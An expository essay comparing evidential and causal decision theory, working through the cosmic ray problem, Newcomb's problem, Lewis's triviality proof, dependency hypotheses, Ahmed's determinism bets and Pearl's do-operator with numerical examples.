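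Being certain of the opposite is just as self-confirming. An agent with s = 1 regards taking the $1 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she values taking the $1 at −$999 and taking the $100 at $100. Two agents can therefore have the same options, utilities and beliefs about cosmic rays, both follow EDT and both predict themselves correctly, yet one receives $99 more than the other.

In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, the agent pays to have itself reset after a ray. They attribute the problem to conditioning, which produces a distribution that includes correlations about what would in fact lead the agent to take the better option. These correlations are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent took it. CDT and FDT agents ignore them and take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares think an EDT agent is open to exploitation because she can't ignore them, and they illustrate this with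 a separate case called XOR blackmail.

### Should she be so sure of what she will do?

An evidentialist can reply that the agent in the cosmic ray problem should not have been so confident that she would take the $1. EDT takes her probabilities as given, so absurd probabilities lead to absurd advice. EDT gives her a reason to take the $1 only once she is almost certain that she will, and it is hard to see what evidence could have convinced her before then that she would turn down an extra $99 for no benefit.

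Jeffrey's *Decision* supports this reply. He says that in any decision problem whose outcome is not clear from the start, no act begins with a probability near 1, although some act will end with a probability that high. By this standard, an agent who starts out almost certain that she will take the $1 has a forecast of what she will do and no longer has a decision to make.

In his chapter, Jeffrey also suggests that when someone judges that A promotes B, her probability of B conditional on A stays fixed while her probability of A changes. For example, as the student warms to the idea of studying, his probability of passing if he studies stays at 0.9. The cosmic ray problem fails this test, because the agent's probability of a ray conditional on taking the $100 falls from 1 to one in a million as s rises from 0 to 0.5. The high probability that counts against taking the $100 therefore depends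 on her not yet having seriously considered taking it, which is a good reason not to rely on that probability.

If this reply works, it answers both the zero-probability objection and the cosmic ray problem. But it adds a restriction on which probabilities an agent may start with. That restriction doesn't follow from the instruction to condition on the act, and CDT recommends the $100 without it.

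Jeffrey's larger purpose for his test was to question whether Newcomb problems are genuine decision problems. He complains that they specify too much. Suppose the agent knows how likely a full box is given each act, and how likely each act is given a full or an empty box. These numbers fix her probability of one-boxing. If the correlation is 99% in both directions, that probability is exactly one half, and she cannot change it by deliberating without giving up one of the numbers she started with.

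This complaint doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which fixes only the predictor's accuracy for each act. There, the probability of a full box conditional on one-boxing is 0.99 whatever r is. By Jeffrey's test, the agent therefore treats one-boxing as promoting a full box, although she knows the predictor has already left. A causal theorist would say this shows a flaw in the test. So the test is more useful against the cosmic ray problem than as a general way to tell causes from symptoms.

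### Should she have any probabilities for her own acts?

A more radical proposal is that an agent has no probabilities for her own acts while she is deciding between them. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that Jeffrey's theory is inadequate because it assigns such probabilities. Isaac Levi later summed up the idea in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

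The best-known argument for it concerns betting. On a view that goes back to Frank Ramsey, having a degree of belief means being disposed to accept certain bets. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show how this view fails when the bet is about the act the agent is currently considering. If someone offers her $200 for taking the $1 bill, she will take it and collect $201, because that is more than $100. Her choice shows that she prefers more money to less, but not how likely she had thought she was to take the $1 bill, because the bet changed what taking it pays.

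Rabinowicz (2002) critically examines this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he grants that offering a bet can disturb the probability it was supposed to measure, but concludes only that probabilities and betting rates are less tightly connected than one might have thought, not that the probabilities don't exist. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the betting argument along with several others, and suggests theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own options. Levi defended the thesis against Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

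Liu and Price think much of the dispute over whether agents have probabilities for their present acts is verbal. If a probability has to show up in the agent's own betting behaviour, she has none for the act she is considering. They then imagine she carries a digital assistant that keeps estimating what she will do. We can model the two together, using her own probabilities where she has them and the assistant's where she doesn't, and this combined model contains probabilities for her present acts. Whether she "has" those probabilities depends on whether we count the assistant as part of the agent.

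This proposal helps EDT only if conditional probabilities don't have to be ratios, because without a P(a) the agent has nothing to divide by. Liu and Price quote Ramsey's remark that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p, when p is up to her. An evidentialist who agrees can take conditional probabilities as basic. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can then get her conditional probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 directly from the predictor's record, and she still takes one box.

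The zero-probability objection then disappears, because no act has a probability that could be zero. The cosmic ray problem also disappears, provided that the agent has no probability for what she would do if no ray hit her. She then has no reason to think that only a ray could make her take the $100, so she can use the ordinary one-in-a-million chance of a ray for both acts. But she has given up Jeffrey's single distribution over her acts and everything else, which made M so simple in EDT.

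Joyce offers a less drastic option, though he defends CDT. He accepts that agents have beliefs about their own acts, but holds that a rational agent who is still deliberating may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that this is the crowding-out thesis in different words. If an evidentialist adopts this view, the agent in the cosmic ray problem may ignore her record of always taking the $1, and she then no longer has that reason to fear taking the $100.

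### Ahmed's defence

None of these replies addresses the older objection that EDT treats symptoms as causes. The standard example is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is pleasant and harmless but indicates a disease, so EDT seems to imply that the agent should not smoke. Evidentialists have tried to avoid this conclusion with the tickle defence and ratification, which both refine the agent's beliefs about her own choice.

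According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey himself that the best act is not always the one with the highest conditional expected utility. In *Decision* he names a causal theory he likes, and keeps his original formula for problems other than Newcomb problems.

Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, decision and causality*, makes no such retreat and argues against the common view that rational choice requires causal knowledge. He goes through settings in economics, quantum mechanics and philosophy where such knowledge seems to make a practical difference. Weirich (2015), reviewing the book, describes the issue as whether a rational choice aims at the efficacious option or the auspicious one, and Ahmed chooses the auspicious one. His position is easier to understand given that, as Schwarz reports, he calls causation "a pointless superstition"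 in the first sentence of the preface.

In his later short book, Ahmed gives a positive reason for leaving causation out of decision theory. He thinks it is a mistake to see one's choices as coming from a part of oneself that can intervene in the world without being subject to it. Decision-making, he says, is as open to outside influence as digestion, and he claims that only EDT fully accommodates this. This directly challenges CDT's hypotheticals, which separate the act from whatever normally produces it. If choices always have causes, an agent who imagines her act without them imagines something that never happens.

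In this defence, the answer to the complaint about symptoms is that a rational agent does not need to set them apart. The defence does not answer the objection from extreme probabilities, and may even strengthen it. An agent who sees her decisions as ordinary events can study them like any others, and the better she predicts them, the closer her probabilities for the acts she won't choose get to zero. Ahmed probably cannot reply that she has no such probabilities, because Liu and Price list him among the critics of the crowding-out thesis. He could still reply that EDT is only meant to give good advice relative to what the agent believes. He would then have to accept that if she is sure that only a cosmic ray could make her take the $100, it is rational for her to leave the money behind.

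## Causal decision theory in terms of conditionals and dependency hypotheses

Ahmed thinks a rational agent has no need to separate what her acts cause from what they merely indicate. Causal decision theorists think she does, and they first tried to do it by changing the kind of "if" in the expected utility formula. The idea goes back to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote in May 1972. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed

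u(A) = P(A > S₁) · u(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) · u(Sₙ)

S₁ to Sₙ are the possible outcomes of an act, exactly one of which will come about. A > S is the subjunctive conditional "if I did A, S would hold".

He preferred this to P(S | A) because an act can be evidence for a good outcome without influencing it, and he wrote that "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act. He had just read Nozick's paper on Newcomb's problem and thought two-boxing was the only rational choice. Unlike his own formula, the usual expected utility formula seemed to conflict with that judgement.

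Stalnaker kept conditioning as the way to revise beliefs. Someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that she won't get the million, and if she had taken one box, she should have bet that she would. Stalnaker saw no reason for her to regret her choice, since choosing differently would have changed the fair betting odds but not the contents of the box.

His formula also covers cases where a correlation is partly causal, or where the agent doesn't know whether it is. He imagines a man deciding whether to smoke who finds two explanations of the link with cancer equally likely: smoking causes cancer, or a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose the man thinks that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, and that he is as likely to smoke as not. If the gene is responsible, his risk is 12.5% whatever he does. If smoking is responsible, his risk is 20% if he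 smokes and 5% if he doesn't. Averaging over the two explanations gives a risk of 16.25% if he were to smoke and 8.75% if he were not, a difference of 7.5 points, whereas EDT would use the full 15-point difference between smokers and non-smokers.

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, developed the proposal. They start from the thought that someone facing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. They then distinguish two quantities, where D(O) is how desirable the agent finds a fully specific outcome O:

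V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · D(O)

U(A) = Σ P(A > O) · D(O)

V is Jeffrey's news value. U measures the act's efficacy, which is how well it would serve the agent's goals. Gibbard and Harper argue that U is the genuine expected utility.

### Lewis's triviality result

V and U would always agree if there were a conditional whose probability was always P(S | A). Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proved that no such conditional exists except in trivial cases. The student example from the start illustrates how the proof works. The student's probability of passing is 0.55 overall and 0.9 conditional on studying.

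Let A be "he studies" and S be "he passes", and suppose P(A > S) = P(S | A) for every probability function he might come to have.

1. If he learned that he will pass, his new probability for S would be 1, both overall and conditional on studying. By the supposed equation, A > S would then have probability 1 too. So P(A > S | S) = 1.
2. If he learned that he will fail, the same reasoning gives A > S a probability of 0. So P(A > S | not-S) = 0.
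3. His present probability for A > S is the average of these, weighted by how likely he is to pass or fail: 1 × 0.55 + 0 × 0.45 = 0.55.

But the equation required 0.9. It can hold for every probability function only if studying and passing are probabilistically independent, and the same is true of any other pair of propositions to which every step of the argument applies.

The proof applies the equation both to what the student believes now and to what he would believe after learning something. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, Lewis considers the reply that the equation need not hold for every probability function. That reply wouldn't help much in decision theory, because an agent's probabilities change while she deliberates, and a conditional that satisfied the equation only for her initial probabilities would soon stop satisfying it.

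The result doesn't favour either theory, because an evidentialist needs only the ratio P(A & S) / P(A) and never has to claim that a proposition "if A, then S" has that probability. The result does mean that the hooked arrow in the shared formula forms a proposition that can be true or false in Gibbard and Harper's version, but is only a way of writing a conditional probability in EDT.

### Nearest worlds and backtracking

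To use U, the agent needs to know when a subjunctive conditional is true. According to Stalnaker's 1968 analysis, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C is true in the nearest possible world where A is true, meaning the one most like the actual world. Lewis allowed that several such worlds could be equally near, or that there could be ever nearer worlds without a nearest one.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with the supposition that Nazi Germany had built nuclear weapons in 1944. If we take the supposition subjunctively, we imagine history as it was up to that time, add the weapons while changing as little else as possible, and work out what would have happened next. Hitler would probably have used them. If we take it indicatively, we add it to what we already believe, including that no such weapon was used, and conclude that something, perhaps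 sabotage, must have stopped him from using them.

But people don't always hold the past fixed when they use subjunctive conditionals. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone who has taken both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and walked away with $1,000. Many people can hear both of these as true:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got $1,000,000.
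- If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected you to take two, and you would have got nothing.

The first is a *backtracking* conditional, because it involves reasoning from the act back to what must have happened earlier to produce it. If an agent evaluates U with backtracking conditionals, the probability of "if I took only box B, it would be full" is about equal to the predictor's accuracy, and one-boxing maximizes U just as it maximizes V. Causal theorists therefore have to rule out backtracking conditionals.

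The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues for doing so with the example of someone at the edge of a cliff. She shouldn't suppose that if she were to jump, she would have a parachute, even if she is the kind of person who would only jump with one. The example is persuasive about backtracking but doesn't count against EDT. She can see that she has no parachute, so conditioning on a jump doesn't make her think she has one, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem can't see into the box.

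It is also difficult to say how to rule out backtracking. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, hoped to do it without relying on causation. He measured the nearness of worlds by how well they match in particular facts and how far they conform to each other's laws, and argued that this makes an important class of conditionals sensitive to the difference between past and future. He then analysed causation in terms of those conditionals. Brian Skyrms distrusted ordinary conditionals because he thought them ambiguous, and stipulated that his hold fixed whatever the act doesn't influence. The stipulation is simpler, but the agent must know what her act influences before she can evaluate the conditional, so her world-model has to contain causal facts from the start.

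These theories are also "causal" in a narrower sense than the name suggests. Gallow discusses a case from Brian Hedden in which you want a window broken and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw too, your rock will knock the other away and break the window instead. Your throw would then cause something you want, but it would be wasted effort because the window breaks either way, so U correctly favours doing nothing. Hedden concludes that the theory should be called "counterfactual". Gallow thinks "causal" is fine, because the theory is about what an agent can *influence*, and you can't influence whether the window breaks.

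### Outcomes that depend on chance

The nearest-world formula assumes that for each act there is a fact about which outcome would result. Gallow shows what goes wrong without such a fact, using a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Taking the bet loses either $99 or $100. But if the coin is tossed only when you accept, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. In that case, "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both untrue and get probability zero. The U of accepting is then zero, the same as that of refusing, so the formula permits a bet that is certain to lose at least $99.

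Skyrms avoided the problem by dividing the world into factors that the agent may influence and factors that she can't. Let each Kᵢ be a full specification of the factors outside her influence, and each Cⱼ a specification of factors she may influence. The *K-expectation* of an act is

EU_K(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · U(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A)

For the bet, let K specify that the coin is fair. If K holds and the agent accepts, heads and tails each have probability 0.5. Without using any fact about how the coin would land, we can calculate the K-expectation of accepting as 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, so the agent refuses.

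Lewis's formula is shorter:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(Kᵢ & A)

Each K is now a *dependency hypothesis*, a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. U(K & A) is the news value of K and A together, so Lewis allows ordinary conditioning once K is fixed. An evidentialist can divide up the possibilities in the same way, but would then compute

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | A) · U(Kᵢ & A)

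The two formulas differ only in the weight on K. Under CDT, the agent doesn't treat her act as evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, although she may treat it as evidence about everything else.

Lewis also proposed to build the hypotheses out of conditionals about chances. A hypothesis might include "if I took the bet, the chance of heads would be 50%", which can be true even when there is no fact about how the coin would land. Lewis had misgivings about assuming that there is always a fact about the chances, and Joyce thought they were justified. Joyce thinks, for example, that the actual facts don't determine the chance that a child you never had would grow up to be a dentist.

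Joyce's version therefore uses imaging, which Howard Sobel had also used. For each world W and act A, let W^A be a probability distribution over worlds where the agent does A. The probability of C imaged on A is

P^A(C) = Σ_W P(W) · W^A(C)

and the expected utility of A is the average utility of the worlds, weighted by P^A.

For a world in which you refuse the bet, W^A might split its probability equally between a world where you accept and the coin lands heads and a world where you accept and it lands tails. The expected utility is again −99.5. In the dentist case, there is no exact chance for the imaged probability to equal, so Joyce requires only that it stay within bounds set by the agent's views about the chances.

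Lewis said that causal theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls thinking that this understated the differences, and arguing against it in 1982. Gallow's proofs support Lewis in a wide range of cases. They show that Joyce's, Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas agree if there are always facts about the chances and the agent has no information about the future beyond what the chances reflect. If there are always facts about the outcomes as well, these three formulas also agree with Gibbard and Harper's. The differences don't affect Newcomb's problem.

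### Two dependency hypotheses for Newcomb's problem

The agent in Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, so only two dependency hypotheses are possible. Let m be her probability for the hypothesis that the box is full.

| | Full whatever I do (m) | Empty whatever I do (1 − m) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

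In the shared formula, q₁ and q₂ now both equal m, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever m is. If she is undecided, m is 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Once she is nearly certain she will take both boxes, m falls to about 0.01 and the values fall to about $10,000 and $11,000. She now expects to end up with far less money, as Stalnaker said she should, but she still has no reason to change her mind.

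*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the same point with the example of a friend who has seen inside the box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the box is full or empty. The agent knows this without asking, so it seems she should act on it. An evidentialist has to explain why the agent should ignore advice that she knows any well-informed friend would give.

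CDT can recommend one-boxing if the agent thinks her choice might affect what is in the box. Stalnaker assumed that there was no backward causation, but an agent might give some probability c to a third hypothesis, "full if I take one box and empty if I take both". Taking one box then adds $1,000,000 × c to her expected payoff, while taking both adds $1,000 whichever hypothesis is true. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff when c is above 0.001, which is also the threshold for q₁ − q₂ in the shared formula.

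A causal graph can also represent a dependency hypothesis, and an intervention in the graph then gives the effects of each act.

### Bets on a deterministic past

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent can suppose a different act while holding fixed whatever she doesn't influence. In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature together determine every later event, including her choice. So if she had chosen differently, either the past would have been different or some event would have violated the actual laws, yet she doesn't seem to influence either. Lewis answered that the nearest world where she chooses differently matches the actual past until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" violates the actual laws.

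Ahmed devised cases in which the stakes depend on exactly these facts. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P, and she must take one:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. She believes in determinism, so she knows that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1.

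P is about the past, which Suzie can't influence. If p is her probability for P, CDT apparently gives

EU(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

EU(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

and recommends Bet 1, which is better by $9 in both columns. So the theory tells her to take a bet she is certain to lose when she could take one she is certain to win. EDT recommends Bet 2. It would do so even if she had some doubts about determinism. If she thinks P is false in any indeterministic world, and her choice tells her nothing about which kind of world she is in, Bet 2 has the higher news value as long as she is more than 9/11, or about 82%, confident in determinism.

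I think Suzie's case is a more serious problem for CDT than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that people who take both boxes and find box B empty never had a chance at the million. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares them to dark-haired people pressing a button that pays a million only to blondes. The causal theorist could likewise say that Suzie is unlucky in her past if she takes Bet 1 and loses. This comparison is weak because taking both boxes when box B is full is unlikely but possible, whereas Bet 1 can never win without a violation of the laws, whatever the past was like.

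It also shows a gap in Lewis's formula. To evaluate Bet 1, Suzie needs the news value of taking Bet 1 when P is true. She gives that combination probability zero, so its news value is undefined, for the same reason that EDT can't evaluate an act the agent is certain not to perform. The formula gives no recommendation until someone specifies a value for that combination.

Letting the laws vary doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can also bet on the laws. Suppose she is 99% sure that L, a complete set of deterministic laws, is true. She must affirm or deny L, and gets $1 if she is right. Let a be her probability that L is true and she will affirm it.

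- If L is true and she will affirm it, affirming pays $1. But denying would also pay $1, because a different act would require a miracle and L would then be false.
- If L is true and she will deny it, denying pays nothing. Affirming would pay nothing either, because L would then be false.
- If L is false, and would be false whatever she did, only denying pays.

Affirming has an expected value of a and denying has an expected value of a + 0.01, so she should deny something she is 99% sure of.

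Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, takes the conflict to show that CDT requires agents to disbelieve in determinism, so if determinism is true, only people who are wrong about the basic structure of reality can choose rationally. He assumes that people can choose rationally without being wrong about this, and concludes that determinism is false. It seems more reasonable to doubt CDT than to settle a question about physics in this way.

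Another suggestion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Christopher Hitchcock, is that an agent should pretend while deliberating that her act is free of causal influence. This helps explain why she may ignore the usual causes of her act, but it doesn't help Suzie. If Suzie pretends that nothing in the past causes her choice, she must treat P as false whatever she does, so she takes Bet 1 to avoid losing $10 and needlessly loses $1.

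Other causal theorists have changed CDT. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts that Newcomb's problem supports CDT and that Ahmed's cases support EDT, and proposes a hybrid meant to give the right answer in both. In this hybrid, an option's value depends on how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes it and the facts her decision doesn't affect are as they actually are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Elga, Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson have also proposed amendments, while Joyce, Fusco and Calum McNamara defend CDT against the objection.

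Gallow prefers to change the account of conditionals. He denies, on the causal reading, both that the past would have been different if you had chosen otherwise and that the laws would have been broken. *Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* gives a semantics that lets a theorist hold both the past and the laws fixed. This semantics fits what most people believe about what they can influence, but a hypothetical with the same past, the same laws and a different act can't describe any one possible world. Causal theorists who accept the semantics can no longer object to FDT merely because its hypotheticals describe something impossible.

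## Causal graphs and the do-operator

To apply Lewis's, Skyrms's or Joyce's formula, an agent has to know what her acts influence, and she needs a way to represent that knowledge and calculate with it. A common way is a causal graph with a probability distribution attached. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this approach, as did the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Yudkowsky and Soares use Pearl's version to define CDT because they think it is perhaps the most complete account of causal structure and among the easiest to formalise.

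### What the arrows mean

A *directed graph* consists of variables joined by arrows. It is *acyclic* if following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and its *descendants* are those reachable from it by following arrows.

A graph fits a joint distribution if multiplying each variable's probability given its parents gives back the whole distribution:

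P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. A *Bayesian network* is a graph together with a distribution that it fits.

Take the student and his exam again, in the version where the textbook is useless and conscientious people tend both to study and to pass. Suppose half of all students are conscientious. Of the conscientious ones, 15 in 16 study and 95% pass. Of the others, 1 in 16 study and 15% pass. The graph has an arrow from conscientiousness to studying and another from conscientiousness to passing, so

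P(c, s, r) = P(c) × P(s | c) × P(r | c)

where c, s and r are the values for conscientiousness, studying and the result. The probability of studying and passing is 0.5 × 0.9375 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.0625 × 0.15 = 0.45, and the other three combinations also come out as they did in the student's original distribution. His probability of passing is still 0.9 if he studies and 0.2 if he doesn't.

There is no arrow between studying and passing. Once we know whether someone is conscientious, learning that he studied tells us nothing more about his result. This is an instance of the *causal Markov condition*, under which a variable, given its parents, is probabilistically independent of everything that is not its descendant. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, pairs it with a *minimality condition*, which forbids any arrow that the independences don't require. He also points out that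 direct causal dependence is relative to the choice of variables. If we leave conscientiousness out of the graph, nothing in it explains the correlation between studying and passing, so we have to draw an arrow between them.

The arrows in a Bayesian network need not be causal. We could reverse the arrow between conscientiousness and studying and still fit the same distribution, because P(c) × P(s | c) equals P(s) × P(c | s). Yudkowsky and Soares's network for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the agent's act to her predisposition, although her act doesn't cause her predisposition. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw a similar arrow from the agent's decision to the prediction. They add that reversing it wouldn't make it causal either, since changing the prediction wouldn't change the decision.

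In a *causal* graph, every arrow must represent direct causal influence. We can add more detail by giving each variable a *structural equation*, which determines its value from its parents and from background variables. The background variables have no equations, and all the remaining uncertainty is about their values. For example, in a world where the textbook works, we might let luck be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The student passes if he studies and the number is below 0.9, or if he doesn't study and the number is below 0.2.

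### Defining do(X = x)

To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. Pearl writes do(X = x) for this. To get the new distribution, we take the factorised one, delete the factor for X, and fix X at x wherever it appears in the other factors:

P(v | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X

This formula, called *truncated factorisation*, holds for combinations of values in which X is x. All other combinations have probability zero.

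For the student with the useless textbook, we delete P(s | c):

P(pass | do(study)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55

Conditioning on his studying gives 0.9 because it raises the probability that he is conscientious from 1/2 to 15/16. Intervening leaves that probability at 1/2, so he passes with probability 0.55 whether we make him study or stop him from studying. His expected utilities are then −3.05 for studying and 1.85 for not studying, as in his original lazy calculation, and a causal theorist will agree with that calculation if the textbook is useless.

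If the textbook works, the graph has a single arrow from studying to passing. No arrow points at studying, so intervening gives the same 0.9 and 0.2 as conditioning, and he should study. The two graphs fit the same probabilities for studying and passing but lead to opposite advice.

We can also describe an intervention as surgery on the graph. We erase every arrow into X, set X to x, then follow the arrows out of X and recompute each variable we reach. Every other variable keeps its old probability. With structural equations, we replace the equation for X with "X = x" and leave the others unchanged.

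This procedure never divides by the probability of X = x, so an agent can use it to evaluate an act she is certain not to perform. In the cosmic ray problem, arrows run from the ray to the agent's act and to her hospital bill. Intervening on the act erases the arrow from the ray to the act, so the probability of a ray stays at one in a million and taking the $100 is worth $99.999, however sure she is that she will take the $1. She still needs to know what would follow from taking the $100. A structural equation can supply this even when she is certain to take the $1 and the conditional probability is therefore undefined.

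### Pearl's three levels

Pearl distinguishes questions by how much a model must contain before it can answer them.

- *Association*: how likely is a student to pass, given that he studies? A probability distribution is enough.
- *Intervention*: how likely would he be to pass if we made him study? This also takes a causal graph, or something equivalent.
- *Counterfactual*: he studied and passed, but would he have passed without studying? This generally takes structural equations.

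The luck variable shows why we need more than the graph to answer the last question. If the student studied and passed, his number was below 0.9. He would have passed without studying if it was also below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Now suppose instead that students who don't study pass when their number is *above* 0.8. They still pass 20% of the time, so every intervention has the same result as before. But the student would now have passed without studying only if his number was between 0.8 and 0.9, which has a probability of 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

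EDT needs only a model at the level of association, while CDT needs one at the level of intervention. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an evidentialist could in principle learn her model by watching similar agents face the same decision. A causal theorist could learn hers from a trial that randomly assigns acts to similar agents and records the outcomes. They add that in a Newcomb problem the predictor must not be able to foresee the assignments. If the predictor could, box B would be full for nearly everyone assigned to one-boxing. The trial would then show that being assigned to one-boxing brings in a million, but the causal theorist wants to know the effect of one-boxing when the contents of the box are already fixed.

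### Newcomb's problem on a graph

CDT's rule in this notation is to choose the act a that maximises

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

where V is the utility of the outcome, E is its expected value and x is what the agent has observed. EDT's rule differs only in having ACT = a in place of do(ACT = a).

In Yudkowsky and Soares's causal graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition is a common cause of her act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the box and the act together determine the outcome. Let r be her probability that she has the one-boxing predisposition, and suppose that people always act on their predispositions. The predictor detects them correctly 99% of the time, so the probability that box B is full is

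p = 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r) = 0.01 + 0.98r

If the agent conditions on one-boxing, she becomes certain of a one-boxing predisposition, and the probability of a full box goes to 0.99. If she intervenes on one-boxing, she erases the arrow from predisposition to act. Her probability for each predisposition stays as it was, and so does p. The same happens when she intervenes on two-boxing. Both acts therefore get the same p in the shared formula, and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every value of p, as it was under Lewis's formula. Three values of r show how far apart the two kinds of hypothetical can be:

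| r | P(full given one-box) | P(full given do(one-box)) | EU of one-boxing under CDT | EU of two-boxing under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $893,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $109,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that r should be close to zero for a CDT agent, because anyone who can follow this calculation, including the agent herself, can see that she will take both boxes. Her hypothetical for one-boxing then mostly describes a person with a two-boxing predisposition who takes one box, and she believes that no such person exists. A causal theorist can accept this because a hypothetical is a tool for comparing acts, but the do-operator still gives weight to combinations the agent has ruled out.

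The recommendation depends on drawing the arrows from cause to effect. In the network with an arrow from act to predisposition, setting the act to one-boxing would change the predisposition, and through it the prediction and the contents of the box. The probability of a full box would then be 0.99, so the agent would one-box. A two-boxer therefore has to defend her graph as well as her use of the do-operator.

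### From dependency hypotheses to graphs

Lewis's dependency hypotheses correspond to settings of the variables that the act does not influence. In the Newcomb graph, the only such variable that matters to the outcome is the content of box B. Its probability is the same under both interventions, so CDT's graphical rule becomes

E(V | do(ACT = a)) = P(full) × V(a, full) + P(empty) × V(a, empty)

This is Lewis's formula with "full whatever I do" and "empty whatever I do" as the two hypotheses. In larger problems, each hypothesis has to fix every relevant variable that is not downstream of the act, and perhaps the chances of the downstream outcomes.

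An agent may also be unsure which graph is correct, like Stalnaker's smoker, who doesn't know whether smoking or a gene causes cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach that treats each candidate graph, with its probability distribution, as a dependency hypothesis. The smoker calculates the effect of smoking in each graph, then averages the results, weighting each by how probable he thinks that graph is. This gives the same answer as Stalnaker's formula.

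The do-operator also connects to Joyce's version of CDT, which uses imaging. Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* shows that in acyclic causal models, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. Roughly, the nearest world in which an agent acts differently is one where the background variables keep their values and only the act's own equation changes.

The graph also fills the gap that Ahmed's case of Suzie exposed in Lewis's formula. A structural equation for the payoff gives a value even to the combination she considers impossible, in which she takes Bet 1 and the proposition about the past is true. That value is $10, under the terms of the bet. But the result is the same bad advice, since Suzie still takes the bet she is certain to lose.

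The two formulations differ on a more technical point. In one of Lewis's hypotheses for Newcomb's problem, box B is certainly empty. If we turn this hypothesis into a separate causal model, the box is empty with probability 1 whatever the prediction was. The minimality condition then requires us to remove the arrow from the prediction to the box, even though the prediction caused the box to be empty. Schwarz concludes in *IDT again* that anyone who uses orthodox causal models as dependency hypotheses arguably has to represent the whole problem with one model. Averaging over models then makes no difference, and an agent who conditions on her act within the one model will take only box B. She needs the do-operator to reach two-boxing with such a model.

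### Is a decision an intervention?

An experimenter assigns people to a treatment from outside the system under study, whereas an agent's decision comes from her beliefs, desires and habits, which may be among the variables in the graph. Ahmed's objection to CDT applies here: if choices always have causes, a causal theorist must justify erasing the arrows into them.

Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) made this question the centre of the dispute between CDT and EDT. The paper distinguishes conditioning on an event E from conditioning on an event I that is an action to bring about E. We can picture I as an extra parent of the act, one that overrides the predisposition when it occurs. The probability of a full box is p conditional on such an intervention to one-box, but 0.99 conditional on one-boxing alone. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes Glymour and Meek's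 conclusion that the disagreement "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". Both sides can maximise conditional expected utility, but causal theorists believe that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and evidentialists believe that it does not.

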